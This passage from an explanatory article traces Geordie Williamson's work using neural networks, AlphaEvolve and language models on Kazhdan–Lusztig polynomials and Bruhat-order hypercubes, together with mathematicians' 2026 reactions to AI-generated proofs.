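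One can avoid this by defining a hypercube decomposition purely in terms of the graph, without labels. An interval may then have many such decompositions besides the one that comes from the position of $n$. The team checked the formula on every decomposition of every interval up to $S_7$, which alone has more than three million intervals, and of over a million intervals in $S_8$ and $S_9$. It gave the right polynomial each time. They conjectured that the formula works for any hypercube decomposition. If so, one can calculate the polynomial from any decomposition of the unlabelled interval, and combinatorial invariance for the symmetric groups follows.

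In their abstract, Blundell and colleagues say only that their approach "suggests a solution" for symmetric groups, so Thomas is mistaken when he writes that the mathematicians went on to "formally prove the conjecture". They posted the full mathematical account a day before the *Nature* paper appeared on 1 December 2021, and the journal *Representation Theory* published it in November 2022.

The *Nature* paper also covers parallel work on knots by András Juhász and Marc Lackenby at Oxford. A network learned to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic invariant, from geometric measurements. Saliency analysis then led the team to a new theorem connecting the signature to the knot's geometry.

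### Was this new, or experimental mathematics as usual?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied within days of publication. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), he argued that the *Nature* paper overstated the novelty and importance of the method, and that some of the press had overstated them wildly. He thought ordinary statistics would probably have been enough for the knot theorem.

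Davis gave deep learning more credit for the result on symmetric groups, but he saw it as one more tool of experimental mathematics, in which people had for decades computed many examples, looked for a pattern and tried to prove it. He also objected to the phrase "guiding human intuition". He thought the network mainly showed that many possible conjectures were false and that a few might be worth studying, and that it was unclear how many other problems would suit the technique.

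Much of this is fair. The work follows the old cycle of examples, pattern and proof, and Williamson's own timings show that people still did much of it. He calls it "low-resource AI that you can easily do on a laptop". In his 2026 lecture he paired it with the discovery of murmurations, unexpected oscillations in data about elliptic curves. Researchers found them while trying to understand why linear regression, a much older method than deep learning, could predict a property of the curves.

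Davis's description of the network as a filter for conjectures is less convincing. It fits the first stage, in which good predictions made combinatorial invariance more believable and comparisons between inputs showed which parts of the graph were useful. But the researchers noticed that the extreme swaps were special by examining which edges affected the predictions. Nobody had proposed the idea beforehand and used the network to test it. Experimental mathematicians usually have to decide in advance which quantities to tabulate, but no one knew which to choose for these graphs, which had hundreds or thousands of points.

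On the importance of the result, the best evidence is what other specialists did with hypercube decompositions afterwards.

### What mathematicians built on it

Grant Barkley and Christian Gaetz adapted the hypercube decompositions to prove combinatorial invariance for what they called elementary intervals in the symmetric groups. These include all the lower intervals, which had been the main known case since the 2000s. Their paper, published in *Mathematische Annalen* in 2025, advanced the original problem, although the 2021 conjecture was still open.

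Specialists now call that conjecture the BBDVW conjecture, after the initials of its five authors. *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals* (Barkley and Gaetz, 2024) proves it for intervals that start at the identity and shows how it relates to several newer conjectures. *A note on Combinatorial Invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials* (Esposito and Marietti, 2024) proposes one of these, a purely combinatorial statement about a more restricted kind of decomposition, called "amazing", that would also imply invariance for the symmetric groups. Maxim Gurevich and Chuijia Wang, and Brenti and Marietti, published further papers on hypercube decompositions in 2024 and 2025.

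Another approach is to study the polynomial one coefficient at a time. The constant term is always 1 when $x \le y$, so the coefficient of $q$ is the first that needs a proof. Barkley, Gaetz and Lam (2026) proved combinatorial invariance for it in January 2026, in *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*. If the lengths of $x$ and $y$ differ by no more than four, the polynomial has degree at most 1, so this coefficient determines it. For longer intervals, the polynomial may also have terms in $q^2$ and higher powers. Williamson's institute, SMRI, marked the result with *An interview with Christian Gaetz*.

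By this point several research teams were making steady progress, mostly on symmetric groups, and they routinely used hypercubes. That answers Davis's doubt about significance, at least within this field, but it is little evidence of whether the same method would work elsewhere in mathematics.

### The proof of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results from an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 papers in 372 groups. One of the papers proves the combinatorial invariance conjecture.

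Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent of the results have complete certificates from the proof checker Lean. Goertzen, Lacabanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Webs and exponentially large mu-coefficients* that the proof of combinatorial invariance comes with a Lean verification. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. Williamson and DeepMind had spent more than nine months on a formula that pointed towards the combinatorial invariance conjecture.

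Libedinsky (2026), in *Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities*, describes the proof as being "in full generality", meaning it covers Bruhat intervals in all Coxeter groups. The 2021 formula applies only to symmetric groups, so it could not have been enough for this proof on its own.

Caselli and Marietti had already finished a preliminary version of their paper on special matchings when OpenAI released its manuscript. The conjecture was their main reason for writing the paper. They had found an algorithm that calculates the polynomials from shape alone for a family of intervals in the symmetric groups, including every interval whose bottom element has length 0 or 1. They added a remark about OpenAI's manuscript and said they thought their approach was of independent interest.

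There is good reason to agree with them, because knowing that the shape determines the polynomial doesn't tell us how to get the polynomial from the shape. Libedinsky lists two "natural dreams" behind the combinatorial invariance conjecture: to define Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials directly from the order of the interval, and to classify the intervals by shape. He considers both wide open, even for small infinite groups. The BBDVW conjecture, which does not follow from combinatorial invariance alone, would bring the first dream much closer for symmetric groups, since it would let us calculate the polynomials using any decomposition of the unlabelled graph.

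Libedinsky achieved both dreams in a related setting, with the help of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He replaced the interval with a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and considered a special family of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. He showed that two of these polytopes with the same size and shape have equal polynomials, and how to construct the polynomial from the polytope. In one example, two five-dimensional polytopes with 68 vertices each have the same size and shape although they come from different groups. The standard formula sums over 1,920 group elements in one case and 51,840 in the other, but gives the same polynomial.

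A stronger form of invariance, the flip combinatorial invariance conjecture, also remains open. Two paths through a Bruhat graph are in the same class if one can be turned into the other by repeatedly replacing two consecutive steps with the other two steps that form a diamond with them. Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials depend on how many paths in each class are "increasing" for a suitable ordering of the reflections. The conjecture is that, for the groups that arise from Lie algebras, the shape of a class determines this number. This is false for the symmetries of the icosahedron, so, unlike ordinary invariance, it does not hold for all Coxeter groups. In November, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini proved that the shape at least determines whether the number is 1 (*Flip combinatorial invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, 2026).

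Language models have also begun to take over the method that Williamson and DeepMind used in 2021. *PatternMiner* (2026) describes a system that uses them to train small neural networks and interpret what the networks have learned, work that took people about two and a half months in Williamson's project. One of the paper's machine-generated propositions narrows down a possible failure of combinatorial invariance among intervals of length 13 to pairs of permutations in $S_{12}$ with particular properties. OpenAI's proof rules out such a failure.

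## How has Williamson used AI since 2021, and what has Williamson said about it?

By 2023 Williamson had been working with DeepMind for three years, but he still called deep learning's impact on pure mathematics "modest" in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (Williamson, 2023). He wrote that "it remains hard to use deep learning to aid my mathematical research", but added that doing so was possible and that the potential seemed significant. The essay covers only networks that mathematicians can train without access to very large models. ChatGPT was a few months old, and Williamson left out large language models because their effects on mathematics were difficult to predict.

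Part of the trouble is that engineers developed neural networks for tasks such as recognising images and speech, where small changes to the input rarely matter. A photograph of a tiger still shows a tiger after someone alters a few hundred pixels. Functions in pure mathematics can be far more sensitive. Williamson's example is parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or an odd number of 1s. Changing any single digit changes the answer. A standard network trained on only a tenth of the 1,024 ten-digit strings doesn't reliably get the rest right. In 2022 Williamson, Georg Gottwald and Joel Gibson ran a seminar on machine learning for mathematicians, where they tried with little success to train a network to compute the Möbius function, which depends partly on whether a number has an even or odd number of prime factors.

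Williamson advised mathematicians to try deep learning on problems that are hard because the input has very many dimensions. He also advised them to work with someone experienced in it, since details such as how the input is encoded matter enormously. The 2021 project on Bruhat graphs fitted both pieces of advice.

### From predictions to examples

In 2021 Williamson used a neural network to predict a polynomial. He has since become more interested in using AI to search for examples, such as a set of points joined by as many lines as possible without forming a closed loop of four lines. In January 2026 he called this kind of search "my current obsession".

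In 2024, Williamson published PatternBoost with François Charton, Jordan Ellenberg and Adam Zsolt Wagner. The method alternates between an ordinary search program and a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The search program makes many examples and improves each one through small changes. The transformer trains on the best examples and generates similar ones, which the search program then improves, and the cycle repeats. Williamson and his coauthors used this method to find a counterexample to a conjecture that had been open for 30 years.

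A search like this produces objects of a fixed size, and an example with 20 points may not help find one with 21. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for programs instead. A language model repeatedly rewrites a population of programs, and the system keeps those whose output scores highest. A program can take the size $n$ as its input, so one good program could in principle solve a problem for every $n$.

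### How large a hypercube fits inside Bruhat order?

A hypercube of dimension $d$ has $2^d$ corners. One can think of each corner as a setting of $d$ switches, and move up by turning switches on. The square from 132 to 321 in $S_3$, for example, has two switches.

In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky, Williamson and two co-authors (2026) looked for the largest hypercube among the intervals of $S_n$. They credit Wagner with essential contributions but say that he could not be a co-author "for technical reasons".

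Short intervals are usually hypercubes. In $S_7$, about 93 per cent of the intervals whose ends differ in length by 3 are hypercubes. When the difference is 9, only 64 out of 313,063 are, and beyond that there are none. Figures like these might suggest that the largest dimension grows only in proportion to $n$. The first general lower bound, from Nathan Reading's thesis, is indeed of this kind: $S_n$ contains a hypercube of dimension at least

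$$n - 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{n-2}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The hypercube's dimension $d$ also can't exceed roughly $n \log_2 n$, because the hypercube needs $2^d$ different permutations and there are only $n!$. This limit grows faster than any multiple of $n$.

The team asked AlphaEvolve for pairs of permutations with a large $d$-invariant, rather than for hypercubes. This number comes from the R-polynomials, a companion family to the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. If the lengths of $x$ and $y$ differ by $k$, their R-polynomial begins $q^k - d\,q^{k-1}$, where $d$ is the $d$-invariant. If the interval between them is a hypercube of dimension $d$, the polynomial is $(q-1)^d$ and the invariant is $d$. For example, a square gives $q^2 - 2q + 1$, so its invariant is 2. A simple recursion calculates the $d$-invariant quickly, which makes it a practical score for thousands of programs. There are $(n!)^2$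 pairs, so checking them all is feasible only for very small $n$.

The team had already found, by hand, pairs with $d$-invariant $2n-4$ for even $n$ and $2n-5$ for odd $n$. They wanted to know whether these values were the best possible.

The team began with FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's open-source predecessor, and a cheap language model from the French company Mistral. Within half an hour, FunSearch produced programs that scored $2n$ minus a constant for many values of $n$. After the team made a small change to one program by hand, it scored $2n-5$ for every $n$, no better than the pairs they already had. These experiments cost about 10 US dollars.

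To score AlphaEvolve's programs, the team averaged the $d$-invariant over all $n$ from 10 to 50, so that a program tuned to one size would score badly. They prompted the system for a general construction and ended the prompt with "You got this! I believe in you!!!" After several hours the scores still looked like $2n$. The team let the system run overnight, and by morning it had a program whose scores grew faster than any multiple of $n$. The run tested between 3,000 and 5,000 programs and cost about 70 dollars in calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

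### How people turned the program into a theorem

Most of the winning program did nothing useful. It contained an optimisation routine that the team thinks almost never ran, and a search through many recursive constructions that always settled on the same one. Its scores, however, followed a simple rule. If $\alpha(n)$ is the $d$-invariant of the pair that the program produced in $S_n$, then

$$\alpha(2n) = 2\alpha(n) + n.$$

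Starting from $\alpha(2) = 1$, doubling $n$ gives 4, 12, 32, 80 and so on. In general, $\alpha(2^m) = m\,2^{m-1}$.

Ellenberg then noticed that the permutations have a short description when $n = 2^m$. Number the positions from 0 to $n-1$ and write each number with $m$ binary digits. The bottom permutation $x$ reverses the order of the digits. The top permutation $y$ reverses the order and also changes every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0.

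For $n = 4$, the positions are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Reversing the digits gives 00, 10, 01 and 11, so $x = (0,2,1,3)$ and $y = (3,1,2,0)$. (Counting from 1, these are 1324 and 4231.) Their lengths are 1 and 5. The interval between them consists of the permutations that have exactly one of 0 and 1 in the first half, and hence exactly one of 2 and 3 there too. Four independent choices determine such a permutation:

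- whether 0 comes before 1;
- whether 2 comes before 3;
- whether the first two entries are in ascending order;
- whether the last two entries are in ascending order.

All four answers are yes for $x$ and no for $y$. These are the switches of a four-dimensional hypercube with $2^4 = 16$ permutations. The other eight permutations in $S_4$ have 0 and 1 in the same half. No hypercube in $S_4$ can be larger, because a five-dimensional one would need 32 permutations and $S_4$ has only 24.

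The general case works the same way. A permutation can be drawn as an $n \times n$ grid with one dot in each row and column. The grid can be cut into $n$ equal rectangles whose sides are powers of 2 in several ways, from tall and thin to short and wide. The permutation is "dyadically well-distributed" if every rectangle in every such cut contains exactly one dot. A rectangle of twice the area then holds two dots, which either rise or fall from left to right, and this gives one switch. These larger rectangles come in $m$ shapes, with $n/2$ of each shape, so there are $m\,2^{m-1}$ switches.

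Ellenberg and colleagues used an old criterion for Bruhat order to prove that these permutations are exactly the interval from $x$ to $y$. The criterion compares how many dots two permutations have in every rectangle that reaches into a particular corner of the grid, and the lower permutation never has the larger count. At the corners of the small rectangles, the counts for $x$ and $y$ are equal, so any permutation between them must have the same counts there. This forces exactly one dot into each small rectangle. Conversely, every setting of the switches lies in the interval, because flipping a switch exchanges two entries, changes the length by exactly 1 and leaves the other switches alone. One can therefore climb from $x$ to any setting, and from there to $y$.

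The following table compares the new hypercubes with Reading's bound and with the limit that $n!$ imposes.

| $n$ | Reading's lower bound | New dimension $m\,2^{m-1}$ | Upper limit from $n!$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| 16 | 22 | 32 | 44 |
| 32 | 46 | 80 | 117 |

When $n$ is a power of 2, the new hypercube has at least half the largest possible dimension. The gain over Reading's bound is modest at $n = 8$, and AlphaEvolve added nothing there because the team already had the same pair of permutations, though they hadn't noticed the binary pattern. At $n = 16$, the team's own construction gives a $d$-invariant of 28, compared with 32 for the new one, and the gap widens as $n$ grows.

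Specialists in numerical integration already used dyadically well-distributed permutations because their dots cover a square very evenly. These specialists had counted the permutations, but apparently nobody had noticed that they form a Bruhat interval. The team searched AlphaEvolve's logs for signs that it had taken the idea from this literature and found none. They found earlier programs that reversed binary digits, which AlphaEvolve had dropped because they scored badly when $n$ was not a power of 2. It later reached the same permutations in a different way. The team afterwards thought of a better scoring rule that would have rewarded the earlier programs.

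The result is relevant to Williamson's earlier work with DeepMind, because the formula conjectured in 2021 builds intervals out of hypercubes, and large hypercubes can make this much quicker. It also has a consequence for cluster algebras, which are rings built by repeatedly exchanging some generators for new ones. The generators that never change are called frozen variables, and in the cluster algebras that belong to Bruhat intervals, the number of frozen variables equals the $d$-invariant. This number can be of order $n \log n$, although people had at first guessed that it could not exceed $n-1$.

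Williamson told an audience in January 2026 that AlphaEvolve typically does a reasonable job for a fixed $n$, and that the hypercube theorem was "the only case I know of that provided a general n solution". The paper makes the same point about FunSearch, whose programs seldom work well beyond the sizes on which they evolved. The theorem is therefore good evidence of what such a system can do when the score is quick to compute and the answer has a simple pattern, but a poor guide to how often that happens.

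### Funding and later honours

Some of Williamson's recent funding is explicitly for this kind of work. According to the University of Bonn's *Geordie Williamson receives the Max Planck Humboldt Research Award 2024* (2024), the award is worth 1.5 million euros and that year recognised the use of algorithms in mathematics, microscopy and climate research. It also pays for three postdoctoral positions in Bonn, and the hypercube paper lists it as a funding source. Williamson's 2023 Australian Laureate Fellowship supports several research positions at his institute in Sydney.

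Imperial College London's *Frontiers in Natural Sciences* (2026) lists two Frontiers of Science Awards and the Chauvenet Prize among his other honours. The Mathematical Association of America gives the Chauvenet Prize for expository writing.

### What Williamson said in 2026

In early January 2026, Williamson gave the American Mathematical Society's Colloquium Lectures in Washington, a prestigious series according to SMRI's *Geordie Williamson Invited Speaker at Joint Mathematics Meetings (JMM) 2026* (2026). He said it would be a mistake for mathematicians to react to AI only with "ignorance and fear". He also said that automated proof was still a major challenge and that AI for mathematics was "very much in its infancy".

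Williamson also criticized the lack of settled customs among mathematicians for acknowledging AI or recording the resources it used, and said few mathematicians had the necessary software engineering skills. He warned that curiosity was not the main motive of industry AI labs, and called the integrity of the mathematical community one of its strongest assets.

On 1 April, Williamson told an audience at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge that about 80 per cent of his research now had something to do with AI, Thomas reports. In the talk's abstract, *Human-machine mathematical collaboration with modern AI*, Williamson (2026) described coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, as "a genuine paradigm shift". They had suddenly made it much easier to do experiments and visualise data. In 2023 he had told mathematicians to find an expert collaborator for such work. He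 thought mathematics was entering a "centaur phase", in which people and machines get the strongest results by working together. In his view, a well-chosen question or definition often matters as much as a proof does.

He still thought that coding agents were of little use to people who can't already code, and he wanted mathematicians to have much more training. The same abstract warns that unequal access to models and computing power could threaten "the fundamental democracy of mathematics". The hypercube project is a good example of unequal access. Anyone with a research budget could have paid the 70 dollars for the model calls, but AlphaEvolve was not publicly available, so the team had to run it inside DeepMind.

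Williamson signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which mathematicians published in June 2026 and the International Mathematical Union endorsed. In a comment on its *Signatories* page, he called it "important and timely" and stressed the value of human understanding. He also praised its call for individuals to consider the ethical consequences of their work and act on them. But he disagreed with the point that allows only human authors, which he thought was "already (!) unrealistic". The hypercube paper had followed the older custom, thanking AlphaEvolve in the acknowledgements for "stimulating discussions".

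Williamson gave a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians on 26 July 2026. SMRI's *ICM 2026 Public Lecture by Geordie Williamson* (2026) summarises it as a history of intelligent machinery and an account of how AI can help with conjectures, proofs and understanding. In September he joined a panel on AI in mathematical research at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum.

The mood among mathematicians had darkened by then. In Plus' *AI versus mathematics?*, Marianne Freiberger dates the change to about mid-May, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest open problems. Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. They see solving a problem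 as only a stand-in for the real aim, which is understanding.

Williamson is more hopeful than this, but their views are closer than the word "centaur" might suggest. Williamson too puts understanding first, and he had raised doubts about the AI labs' motives eight months earlier. He differs in expecting the collaboration itself to lead to new mathematics. The number theorist Ben Green took a position in between when he opened a meeting at the Royal Society in late October. According to Plus' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, Green saw potential for a golden age but said that "much of what we value is under threat".

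Results that autumn made Williamson's January description out of date. On 6 October OpenAI released the batch of papers that included the proof of combinatorial invariance and a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, who had worked with Williamson on the counterexamples to Lusztig's expected bound, said a human would have won "an instant Fields Medal". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude and released a 17-million-line formal version in Lean.

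Alpöge's proof roughly fits Williamson's idea of a centaur. OpenAI's proof of combinatorial invariance fits it less well, because the company had given its model thousands of problems at once.

Williamson lectured at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences and Imperial College London in October, and gave the Hirzebruch lecture in Bonn in November. The Imperial abstract still refers to "the first signs" of AI helping to produce research-level mathematics, but it is almost word for word the abstract of a talk he gave in Sydney in June, SMRI's *AI and Humanity's Longest Conversation* (2026), so it isn't evidence of what he thought by October. He does not appear to have published any response to the autumn's proofs, but he has joined the board of *Mathematical Discourse*, a new journal that aims to reward excellent exposition.
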